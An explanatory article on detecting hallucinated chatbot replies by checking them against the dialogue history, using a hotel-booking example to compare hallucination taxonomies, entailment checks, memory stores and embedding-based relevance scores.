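# Detecting hallucinated chatbot replies by checking them against the conversation

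## What it means for a reply to conflict with the conversation

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages with text from a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The text is nearly always fluent, but it can be wrong, irrelevant or inconsistent with something the user or the chatbot wrote earlier. Researchers call such output hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and much later work starts from this definition. For chatbots, the term has widened to cover any content in a reply that conflicts with the user's input, the conversation or facts, or that nothing available supports.

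One way to detect hallucinations is to compare the reply with the conversation it belongs to. A conversation consists of turns, each a single message from the user or the assistant. The dialogue history is everything before the reply being tested, including any standing instructions from the operator and the results of any tools the model has used. The comparison doesn't require an encyclopaedia or a web search because it relies only on this history. It also misses some hallucinations, as a small example shows.

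### A hotel in Lisbon

A user asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon for four people from 12 May, with wheelchair access. The assistant names a hotel with a step-free entrance. The user moves the date to 14 May, and then asks when breakfast is served. The hotel in fact serves it from 8 to 10. Among the replies that the assistant might give are these:

1. Some general remarks about hotels in Lisbon.
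2. "7 to 10, from your arrival on 12 May."
3. "7 to 10, but the entrance has steps."
4. "7 to 10."
5. "8 to 10."

Only reply (5) is both relevant and true. Replies (2) and (3) each contain two claims, where a claim is a single statement that a checker can extract from a reply and test on its own. Replies (2), (3) and (4) all give the wrong breakfast hour, but the more interesting faults are the date in (2) and the steps in (3).

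### Three kinds of conflict

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the reply conflicts with. An input-conflicting reply does not fit what the user asked or supplied. In the paper's example, a model summarises a user's note about a friend called Hill and renames the friend Lucas. A context-conflicting reply contradicts the model's own earlier statements, or itself. For example, a short text about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, calls him Adam Silver at the start and Stern, the name of Silver's predecessor, at the end. A fact-conflicting reply contradicts facts about the world, such as who the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal was.

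Reply (4), the bare "7 to 10", is fact-conflicting, and reply (5) conflicts with nothing. Reply (3) is context-conflicting because it mentions steps, and the assistant had described the entrance as step-free. One of those two statements must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If the hotel does have steps, the original recommendation was the hallucination, which is a much worse error for a wheelchair user than a false mention of steps.

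Reply (2) is input-conflicting because the user had moved the arrival to the 14th. The date 12 May does appear in the user's first message, so a checker that looked only at that message would find that the reply agrees with it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every judgment that something is a hallucination depends on choices that researchers often leave unstated. These choices are a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model can access) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). In the Lisbon case, the policy has to be that the user's latest statement on a subject overrides earlier ones.

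Even strong models make errors of this sort. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) questioned a range of models about small simulated worlds in which the right answer was always known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best overall on the grid-shaped worlds, wrongly answered 0.4% of questions about things directly in view, but 5.9% of those that required tracking a value over several observations.

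Reply (1), the general remarks, is the contested one. Zhang and colleagues count a reply that misreads the user's instruction as input-conflicting. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) applied the same three labels to answers from real chats and found 157 fact-conflicting, 85 input-conflicting and 9 context-conflicting cases. In one of the input-conflicting cases, which closely resembles reply (1), a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model responds with an introduction to the drug.

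Liu and colleagues would probably not call reply (1) a hallucination. Every remark in it may be true, but the reply ignores the goal, which they class as an instruction-following error. Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from answers that are merely unhelpful, such as "The capital of a European country" in response to a question about the capital of France. It is not obvious which category some general remarks about hotels belong in. The label hardly matters for catching the reply, because comparing it with the question exposes the problem either way. It matters more when comparing published detection rates, since a detector that is good at spotting false claims may be poor at spotting irrelevance.

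### Two older divisions

Much of the literature on detection uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The source is the document in summarising, and in dialogue it is the dialogue history along with any reference text given to the system. In their example, a booking system holds a record with a name, Pickwick Hotel, and a moderate price range. If the system describes the hotel as expensive, the hallucination is intrinsic. If it places the hotel in San Diego, the hallucination is extrinsic, since the hotel may well be there but the record contains no location.

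When the conversation is the source, the wrong date in reply (2) and the steps in reply (3) are intrinsic. Ji and colleagues also treat self-contradiction as intrinsic. The breakfast hours in replies (4) and (5) are both extrinsic, even though one set is false and the other is true.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, draw the line in another place. Their factuality hallucinations depart from facts about the world, or cannot be verified against them. Their faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or from the model's own output, and come in three varieties:

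- Instruction inconsistency: a user wants the question "What is the capital of France?" put into Spanish, and the model answers it instead.
- Context inconsistency: a summary moves the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region, where the user's text had it, to some mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency: a worked solution correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues merge the input- and context-conflicting types from the three-way scheme and add logical inconsistency to form faithfulness hallucination. Their example of logical inconsistency occurs within a single answer, whereas the contradiction in reply (3) spans two turns. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers that case by listing conflict with preceding generated text under faithfulness. Huang and colleagues also exclude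 deviations that serve safety guidelines, which might well remove the amphetamine case from the count.

Replies (2), (3) and (4) all give the wrong hour for breakfast, but the table classifies (2) and (3) only by the date and the steps.

| Reply | Zhang and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) General remarks | Input-conflicting (disputed) | No clear place | Faithfulness: instruction |
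| (2) "arrival on 12 May" | Input-conflicting | Intrinsic | Faithfulness: context |
| (3) "the entrance has steps" | Context-conflicting | Intrinsic | Faithfulness: logical |
| (4) "7 to 10" (false) | Fact-conflicting | Extrinsic | Factuality |
| (5) "8 to 10" (true) | No conflict | Extrinsic | No conflict |

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues confuse hallucination with factual error. They keep the word "extrinsic" but redefine it to mean inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose the hotel served breakfast from 7 when the developer gathered that data, but now serves it from 8. Reply (4) would be wrong because it is out of date, but it would not be a hallucination under their definition. The distinction is useful to developers because an outdated fact calls for newer information, while an invented one calls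 for a model that admits ignorance more readily. It is less useful for checking replies in service, because the guest is misinformed either way and few people outside the developer can inspect the training data. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, argues that the overlapping schemes make hallucination rates hard to compare between studies.

### What a reply may add

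Anything in a summary that the document does not support is suspect. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, meaning information added that was not in the article, were erroneous. A checker that flagged every unsupported phrase in those summaries would therefore have been right most of the time. The models were far weaker than today's, so the figure does not carry over to current chatbots. Occasionally an addition was true. For example, one model supplied the year 2016 for a London mayoral election that the article had left undated. Maynez and colleagues call such content a factual hallucination and are willing to accept it when it improves the summary.

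Ji and colleagues observe that unsupported content is more acceptable in dialogue, because users want information or an engaging response, not a repetition of the dialogue history. The Lisbon user asks about breakfast because no earlier turn contains the answer. Any useful reply has to add something that the conversation does not support, so a checker that flagged all such content would flag the correct reply, "8 to 10", along with the false one.

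Ji and colleagues extend this tolerance mainly to open-ended chat, and only when the reply contains no severe factual error. Someone planning a trip, for example, needs the right time. A reply may add information, but the information has to be true, and the conversation can't show whether it is.

In the framework of Liu and colleagues, each claim in a reply is true, false or unknown relative to a reference world. If the reference world is the conversation, "breakfast starts at 7" and "breakfast starts at 8" are both unknown, because no turn mentions breakfast hours. If the reference world is the hotel's own timetable, the claim in reply (4) is false and the claim in reply (5) is true. Even a better method of comparing replies with the conversation could not separate these two, because both stand in the same relation to every turn. A language model acting as checker might still reject "7 to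 10" because its training data happened to include the hotel's hours, but it would then be using evidence from outside the conversation.

How to treat the unknowns is a policy choice. Liu and colleagues would label them as unknown rather than automatically treat them as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues want a clear standard, so they count anything that cannot be verified against established world knowledge as fact-conflicting, though they concede that the issue is complex. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test set for Korean financial chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, is stricter. It counts outside knowledge that the retrieved passages do not support as a hallucination, even if it is correct, and the model should decline to answer when the passages do not contain the answer. Under that rule, replies (4) and (5) both fail, and the assistant should say that it does not have the breakfast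 times. The rule seems sensible for a bank, since an unsupported answer may be correct only by luck, but it would classify most useful answers from a general chatbot with no documents as hallucinations.

### Tools and measures

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, which is labelled neutral. This task is called natural language inference. The model should return "contradiction" for "the entrance is step-free" followed by "the entrance has steps", and "neutral" for the whole Lisbon conversation followed by either breakfast time.

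Designers differ over what neutral should count for. *HalluScan* (2026) scores a reply with N claims as

score = 1 − (1/N) × (sum of the probabilities that the evidence implies each claim).

A neutral claim therefore raises the score much as a contradicted one does, so both breakfast replies look hallucinated. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the probabilities of both implication and contradiction, so a claim scores near zero when all the evidence is neutral towards it.

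An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. Comparing embeddings is a quick way to find the earlier turn about the entrance, but it can't show that the reply agrees with that turn, because "step-free" and "has steps" may also have similar embeddings.

A judge model is a language model prompted to decide whether a reply contains a hallucination. For example, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) prompts the model to act as an auditor of conversations and look for conflicts with the user's intent, the definitions of the available tools and the context.

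A numerical example illustrates the usual measures of a detector. The detector checks 100 replies, 30 of them hallucinated, and flags 40, 24 of them correctly.

- Recall is the share of hallucinated replies that the detector flags: 24 of 30, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged replies that are hallucinated: 24 of 40, or 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 69%. A detector that flagged all 100 replies would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 46%.
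- The false alarm rate is the share of sound replies that the detector flags: 16 of 70, or about 23%.

All these figures depend on how the testers labelled the replies. If they follow the rule in *K-FinHallu* and label "8 to 10" a hallucination, a detector that doesn't flag it loses recall, but if they label it sound, a detector that flags it raises a false alarm.

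## Choosing which earlier turns to compare the reply with

A reply can be checked against four kinds of earlier text: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the assistant's own earlier replies, and results from tools such as a booking system. Their order of authority depends on whether the check is about what the assistant should do or what is true.

### Authority over instructions and over facts

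Developers have largely settled how to rank sources of instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank them in the order system, developer, user, tool, and to follow the more trusted source when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) bases this ranking on how much the system's designer trusts each source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) places the conversation history between the user's message and tool results. The ranking protects against commands that an attacker hides in a web page or email that the model reads.

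Sources should be ranked differently for facts than for instructions. Tool results rank lowest as instructions, but the hotel's booking system is the best authority in the conversation on when breakfast starts. The user is the final authority on when they want to arrive and whether they need wheelchair access, but may be mistaken about the hotel. A checker should therefore accept a tool result as evidence about the hotel and disregard any claim in it that the user now wants a different date.

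The assistant's earlier statements are the weakest evidence. They show only what the assistant said, and if one of them is wrong, later replies that repeat the error can look well supported. If an earlier statement such as "the entrance is step-free" came from a tool result, the checker should compare the reply with that result instead.

### When the user changes a value

In the Lisbon conversation, the user asks for 12 May in turn 1, the assistant makes a recommendation in turn 2, and the user changes the date to 14 May in turn 3. A checker that compares the reply with turn 1 alone will pass a reply that gives 12 May and flag a correct one that gives 14 May. If turn 3 is added, each reply agrees with one turn and contradicts another, so the checker also needs a rule that the latest statement overrides earlier ones.

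A record of the conversation makes the rule easy to apply:

| Fact | Value | Speaker | Turn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | Four | User | 1 | Current |
| Wheelchair access | Needed | User | 1 | Current |
| Arrival | 12 May | User | 1 | Replaced in turn 3 |
| Entrance | Step-free | Assistant | 2 | Current, unconfirmed |
| Arrival | 14 May | User | 3 | Current |

The replaced row is worth keeping because it shows that "12 May" is outdated rather than invented. It also lets the checker pass a correct reply such as "I've moved your arrival from 12 May to 14 May." A fuller version of the record also stores the claims the checker has already tested.

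In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) tested such a record. Their store gives each changeable fact a key, such as the time of a particular meeting, and a new value under the same key marks the old one as no longer current. They ran 1,200 requests against streams of messages in which most facts had changed at least once. With correct keys, no prompt contained a replaced value. When they ignored the keys, 70.3% of prompts contained one, usually alongside the current value.

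The hard part is recognising that two statements concern the same fact. If the store files turn 1 under "arrival" and turn 3 under "check-in date", both dates stay current. When Deng and Sinchaisri made the store miss a fifth of such matches, 37% of prompts contained an outdated value. The damage from false matches is harder to notice. If the store files a departure date under "arrival", it deletes the correct arrival date. At the same error rate, false matches removed the current value for 22.5% of requests.

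Language models were worse at this filing than simple rules. On reworded messages, the rules missed 245 keys but never chose a wrong one, while four models missed only 5 to 25 but misfiled 13 to 93 messages. With the rules, the prompt contained the current value and no stale or misattributed one in 78% of cases, compared with 56% to 64% with the models. The rules had the advantage of a fixed list of fact types. Without such a list, on chats from a public test set, no method matched more than about 6% of updates. All the models were small, so current ones may well do better.

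A strong model might not need a record if it can work out the current value by reading the whole conversation. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that this works in simple cases. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions about a value that had already changed 256 times. But on more complicated logs of 2,048 linked operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for only 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the current state, which is what a good record supplies.

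Guo and colleagues also found that a late mention of an old value can mislead a weaker model. In one test, they took a remark that plainly described the old value as out of date and moved it closer to the question. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, though GPT-4o never did. They tested answering questions, not checking replies, but a judge model faces a similar hazard because a reply that repeats the old value, such as "arrival on 12 May", is itself a late mention.

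It therefore makes sense to put the current value next to the claim. The format of the history may matter too. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when replaced values were listed as separate versioned entries, and 79 when the history was in prose. A judge may do better with a sentence such as "the user moved the arrival from 12 May to 14 May" than with two rows of a table.

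### Corrections that change the whole task

Some corrections replace more than one value. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a memo polished for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed rollout, and the assistant adds root causes but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation. The answer may then match every requirement stated in the conversation but still be written for the wrong reader.

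Lin and colleagues compared conversations that contained equivalent information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous request came before the clarification and 50.0% when it came after. They acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect the weight models give to recent text. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose, perhaps because an early assumption shapes a program's whole structure.

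A record can make this worse by settling an ambiguity too soon. "Wheelchair access" might mean only a step-free entrance, or it might include an adapted bathroom. If the record says "needs step-free entrance", a checker will approve a hotel without an adapted bathroom, even if the user needs one. The status column needs an "unresolved" option alongside "current" and "replaced".

### Refining a request or changing the subject

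Suppose the Lisbon user then asks for a hotel in Porto from 20 May. Turn 3 is irrelevant to the new arrival date, and a checker that still relied on it would flag a correct reply. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (*Beyond Continuity*, 2026) call such a change of subject a pivot, and a message that continues the current subject a refinement. They tested whether models could tell the two apart and select the relevant earlier turns.

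The researchers spliced existing conversations together to get test conversations with known answers. They took the first two to four user turns of one conversation, with their replies, and appended the opening of another. The first user message after the join was therefore a pivot, and no earlier turn was relevant to it. The conversations came from TopiOCQA, a set of factual question-and-answer sessions based on Wikipedia, and Multi-Session Chat (MSC), in which people chat as invented characters. At each user turn after the first, the model had to answer, label the message and list the relevant earlier turns.

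The table gives the F1 for detecting pivots and the "over-carry" rate, which is the share of pivots at which the model listed any earlier turn as relevant.

| Model | TopiOCQA: F1 | TopiOCQA: over-carry | MSC: F1 | MSC: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 0% | 76% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 1% | 70% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 0% | 71% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 0% | 62% | 4% |
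| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 88% | 55% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 45% | 81% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 78% | 63% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 37% | 3% | 50% | 20% |
| Phi-4 | 37% | 0% | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 76% | 30% | 99% |

GPT-4o mini had the best F1 on MSC but listed old turns as relevant at every pivot. Evidently, a model can detect a new subject and still treat turns about the old one as relevant. Sinha and colleagues suggest having one component label the message and ordinary code empty the list of relevant turns whenever the label is "pivot".

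They attribute the low F1 of Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to missed pivots. But in their own figures, both models scored about 73% to 74% on refinements, and labelling every message a refinement would have scored roughly 90%. The models must therefore have mistaken many refinements for pivots, and a checker that made this mistake would discard earlier turns it needed.

Explicit signals helped models detect the pivot. When Sinha and colleagues began it with a phrase such as "switching gears", Llama's F1 on MSC rose from 55% to 77%. Most models detected the pivot less often as they moved it from the second user turn towards the twentieth, and the decline was steeper in models that do not reason before answering. All ten models are now old, and the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

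Real conversations rarely change subject as cleanly as the spliced ones. The breakfast question raises a new subject but concerns the same hotel. A checker that treated it as a pivot and dropped turns 1 to 3 would miss both the outdated arrival date and the contradiction about the steps. Sinha and colleagues did not measure how often models omit a relevant turn, because it is hard to say which turns a refinement needs. This is a serious gap for detection, since too little context reduces recall and too much causes false alarms.

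Some earlier requirements still apply after a real pivot. The user who moves on to Porto still needs wheelchair access, and the operator's instructions still apply. The check should drop the old hotel and its dates but keep those requirements.

### How much of the conversation to read

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers usually pay by the token. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) uses the example of a conversation with 500 messages averaging 50 tokens each. On that basis, the options compare as follows at the last message:

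| What the checker reads | Approximate tokens | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 25,000 | Nothing, though the model may use it badly |
| Last ten messages | 500 | Everything earlier |
| Ten retrieved messages | 500, plus a search | Anything the search ranks too low |
| Summary | A few hundred, plus the cost of writing it | Whatever the summariser left out or got wrong |

The number of tokens needed to check every reply against the full history grows with the square of the conversation's length. Checking all 250 assistant replies this way would take about 3 million tokens.

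Studies disagree on whether reading the whole conversation improves accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about conversations that, according to *WhenLoss* (2026), average 121,000 tokens. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), models that read the whole history generally recalled more than a system that stored extracted facts, which reduced about 101,600 tokens to 2,900. The fact-based system became cheaper after roughly ten interactions. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) reports 66.8% accuracy with a few selected turns and 63.0% with the whole history, which cost 29 times as much. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. In *MoM* (2026), the model scored 52.6% with about 3,000 tokens of retrieved turns and 27.0% with the whole history, even though the full text fitted within its limit.

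These experiments used different models and measured how well they answered, not how well they checked replies, so the results don't give a single ranking of selection methods for checkers. In a conversation as short as the Lisbon one, there is little reason not to compare the reply with every earlier turn. In a conversation of hundreds of messages, comparing it with a well-chosen selection takes much less computation and may be just as accurate.

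A window of recent turns can never include an old value and omit the correction, because it runs without gaps up to the present. However, it can leave out earlier statements that the reply contradicts. With a window of two messages, a checker may miss the statement about the step-free entrance and find nothing wrong with "the entrance has steps".

Retrieval doesn't guarantee this, because the search may return turn 1 and miss turn 3. *SAGE* (2026) describes a person whose health had declined from "Excellent" to "Poor". The search ranked that update outside the top ten but returned an older one, from "Good" to "Excellent", and the model answered "Highly Positive". The system made 39 errors on questions about changed facts, 36 of them because the relevant memories did not reach the top ten. Embeddings don't solve this, since "from 12 May" and "from 14 May" are about equally close to a question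 about arrival. A safer search would collect every mention of the arrival date and then sort by turn.

### Errors in summaries and memory stores

A summary is itself model output, so it can contain hallucinations. Lin and colleagues point out that it may also keep a statement but omit that the user was unsure of it or later withdrew it. A checker that relies on the summary will then compare the reply with something the user never settled on.

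Memory stores, which save extracted facts for use in later conversations, have similar faults. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on long simulated conversations with about 15,000 labelled facts. On the shorter of the benchmark's two versions, MemOS saved 74% of the facts it should have, and the other systems whose extraction could be tested saved between 15% and 43%. The systems did worse at updating facts, correctly recording between 5% (Memobase) and 62% (MemOS) of the changes. Nearly all the failures were omissions, often because the system had never stored the original value and so had nothing to update.

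The researchers also had the simulated assistant mention false details that the user did not confirm, and measured what share of them each system kept out of its store. Memobase, which saved the fewest true facts, kept out 81%. MemOS kept out 45%, and only 29% on the longer version. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, but these figures do not favor MemOS.

A falsehood saved in a summary or store is more dangerous for a checker than a missing fact. When a fact is missing, the reply looks unsupported, which may prompt someone to look further. But if the store has saved something the assistant made up as a fact about the user, a reply that repeats it looks correct and a reply that contradicts it looks hallucinated. This is why the Lisbon record has a "speaker" column. It is also a reason to keep the original messages, so that the checker can use the summary or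 store to find the right turn, then compare the reply with that turn's original wording.

### Pronouns and missing words

Suppose the user had asked, "Does it have breakfast?", and the assistant had replied, "Yes, from 8." Neither message mentions a hotel, so a search based on either is unlikely to find the turn that describes it, and an entailment model cannot determine what "yes" affirms. The checker first has to rewrite the exchange as a complete claim, such as "The recommended hotel in Lisbon serves breakfast from 8."

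The checker also has to interpret corrections using earlier turns. The user might have changed the arrival date by writing "make it two days later", which contains neither "arrival" nor "14 May". The checker must combine this message with turn 1 to enter 14 May in the record. Otherwise, 12 May remains the current value and the checker flags the correct reply.

Rewriting can introduce errors too. If the assistant has recommended two hotels, "it" could mean either, and a wrong guess can make two true statements seem to contradict each other. Names can be just as ambiguous. In the main experiment by Deng and Sinchaisri, all 145 of their store's remaining errors involved people who shared a first name. Favouring the person in the current conversation, or someone connected with them, reduced the share of prompts containing the wrong person's details from 12.1% to 3.2%. The method could not help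 when the store held two people both named "john", so a record needs a separate label for each person or hotel from its first mention.

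## Comparing the reply with the user's question

The checks that need the least computation compare the reply only with the user's current question. They measure relevance, or how closely the subject of the reply matches that of the question. Reply (1) in the Lisbon example, which makes general remarks about hotels, fails this test. Relevance checks can miss the wrong date and the wrong hour in the other replies because those errors don't change the subject.

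### Cosine similarity

The simplest check takes the embeddings of the question and the reply, q and r, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

The top line multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The checker flags the reply if the cosine falls below a chosen threshold.

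Suppose the Lisbon user's question is "When does the hotel serve breakfast?" Reply (1) discusses hotels but not breakfast, so its cosine similarity to the question should be fairly low. Replies (4) and (5), written out as full sentences, differ by one digit and should score almost the same. A reply that only repeats the question gets a perfect score. If the checker first rewrites the question as "When does the recommended hotel in Lisbon serve breakfast?", the gap between reply (1) and the others may shrink, because the rewritten question is more similar to general remarks about Lisbon hotels.

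Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, attributes the insensitivity to facts to how embedding models are trained. They learn to place related texts close together and unrelated ones further apart. Texts count as related if they share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the embeddings of "Sydney" and "Canberra" should therefore be close together. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis and does not prove that it holds for every embedding model of this type.

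Some factual errors change the vocabulary of a reply. Marín had a non-expert answer questions from memory and collected 212 wrong answers, each paired with a correct one. Someone asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, which brings in words from another part of biology. Someone who invents the rules of an American retirement account may use only the ordinary language of tax and pensions, and a wrong breakfast hour changes the vocabulary even less. Marín expects errors that bring in words from another subject to be the easiest to detect.

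Embedding models handle numbers particularly poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers, one giving Alice a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model passed if the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question. On average, the models were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With single-digit whole numbers, the best model reached 62.5%.

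That test was easier than the Lisbon one in one important respect, because the question itself contained the number that determined the correct answer. "When does the hotel serve breakfast?" doesn't indicate whether 7 or 8 is correct, so even an embedding model that represented numbers perfectly couldn't choose between them. A checker that reads only the latest question can't verify the date in reply (2) either, because the user gave the correct date in turn 3. Deng and colleagues left date comparisons out of their test because such comparisons are more complex.

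### Generating questions from the reply

A question and a good answer to it may use quite different words. Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents before answering, gets around this by comparing the user's question with other questions. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, compute its "answer relevance" score as follows:

1. Give the reply to a language model and ask it to write a question that the reply would answer. Repeat this to get n questions.
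2. Embed the generated questions and the user's real question.
3. Take the cosine between the real question and each generated one, and average the results.

As a formula, with q for the real question and q₁ to qₙ for the generated ones:

answer relevance = (1/n) × [cos(q, q₁) + … + cos(q, qₙ)]

The idea is that a reply which answers the user's question should contain enough information to reconstruct that question. Ragas generates questions from the reply, three by default, and scores how similar they are to the user's. In an example from its documentation page, *Answer Relevancy*, the user asks when the first Super Bowl took place, and the reply "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917. A reply with the wrong year would presumably have scored about the same, since a question asking for the date doesn't contain the date. Es and colleagues state that the score does not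 take factuality into account.

The score penalises incomplete answers. If a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the reply gives only the location, the questions generated from it will all be about location. Es and colleagues tested the score on this kind of fault, using questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT wrote an ordinary answer and a deliberately incomplete answer to each question, and human annotators chose the more relevant of the two. The Ragas score agreed with them in 78% of cases, compared with 52% when ChatGPT was asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10. The differences between answers were subtle, so the result is little evidence of how well the score catches a reply on the wrong subject. *ARES* (2023) trains language models as judges for each system and reports an average improvement of 14.4 percentage points over Ragas in evaluating answer relevance.

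In the Lisbon case, "The hotel serves breakfast from 7 to 10" and "The hotel serves breakfast from 8 to 10" both lead to the question "When does the hotel serve breakfast?", so their scores may be identical. Reply (3) might also produce a question about the entrance, which would lower its score. But a true remark that the entrance is step-free would lower the score just as much, because the method penalises the extra subject, not the contradiction.

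Short replies can get low scores even when they are correct. From "8 to 10" alone, a language model might generate a question about office hours or a child's age rather than the one the user asked. The checker can avoid this by first expanding the reply into a full sentence. However, if it takes the missing words from the user's question, it assumes the relevance it is supposed to measure.

### Combined divergence scores

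Some detectors combine several measures of distance between question and reply. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, used such a score as a baseline for comparison with their own method:

divergence = 0.4 × D_cos + 0.2 × D_euc + 0.2 × D_angle + 0.2 × D_JS

D_cos is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and D_angle is that angle as a fraction of 180 degrees. D_euc is the straight-line distance between the embeddings, divided by twice the square root of the number of entries in each. A standard function turns each embedding into a probability distribution, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far apart they are. A higher total means a worse match between the reply and the question.

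In practice, the four-term score is little more than the cosine in another form. Embeddings from the model that Li and colleagues used are normally vectors of length 1 with 384 entries. For such embeddings, the angle and the straight-line distance both follow from the cosine. The scaling also makes the straight-line term tiny, and the Jensen–Shannon term is even smaller. At a cosine of 0.6, those two terms together contribute less than 0.005 to a total of about 0.22.

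The scores in the next table are invented to illustrate the pattern, except for the divergence column, which is calculated from the invented cosines using the formula. Each reply is assumed to be a full sentence.

| Reply | Cosine (invented) | Answer relevance (invented) | Divergence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) General remarks | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| (2) "arrival on 12 May" | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
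| (3) "the entrance has steps" | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| (4) "7 to 10" (false) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| (5) "8 to 10" (true) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

A cosine threshold of 0.5 would catch reply (1) and pass the rest. To catch reply (4), the checker would have to flag everything below 0.82, including the correct reply.

Li and colleagues reported results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated reply a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 1 means that every hallucinated reply gets a more suspicious score than every sound one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Unlike recall or the false alarm rate, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

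On questions about films, the divergence score had an AUC of 0.69 for replies from Llama-2-7B and 0.49 for replies from Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than chance. It is not entirely clear whether Li and colleagues compared the reply with the question, as in the formula in their appendix, or with the correct answer, as the main text describes.

### Repeating the comparison with paraphrases

Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, proposes a more elaborate comparison. It needs many replies to the same question, so it is no longer cheap. In the experiments, Halperin produced 10 paraphrases of each prompt and had GPT-4o answer each one four times. The method embeds every sentence from the prompts and the replies, then groups the sentences into shared topics. The final score is

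S = (0.7 × JSD + 0.3 × W) / H

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mix of topics in the prompts and the mix in the replies, averaged over the paraphrases. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the prompt sentences' embeddings would have to move to match the distribution of the reply sentences' embeddings. H is the entropy of the prompts' topics, which is higher when the prompts spread evenly over many topics. Dividing by H is meant to adjust for complex prompts.

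In a first set of three prompts, the score rose with the creative freedom each prompt allowed. It was 0.29 for a factual summary about the Hubble Space Telescope, 0.33 for an interpretation of *Hamlet* and 0.59 for an invented ethical dilemma, which was legitimate fiction.

A second set included a nonsensical request to explain a connection between Baroque music and quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Halperin treated any coherent answer as a hallucination. This prompt scored 0.11, the lowest of all seven, and would still have been lowest in its set without the division by H. GPT-4o had produced much the same fabrication each time, one that stayed close to the subject of the prompt. Halperin concludes that the score measures instability, not factual correctness, and that no single threshold suits every kind of task.

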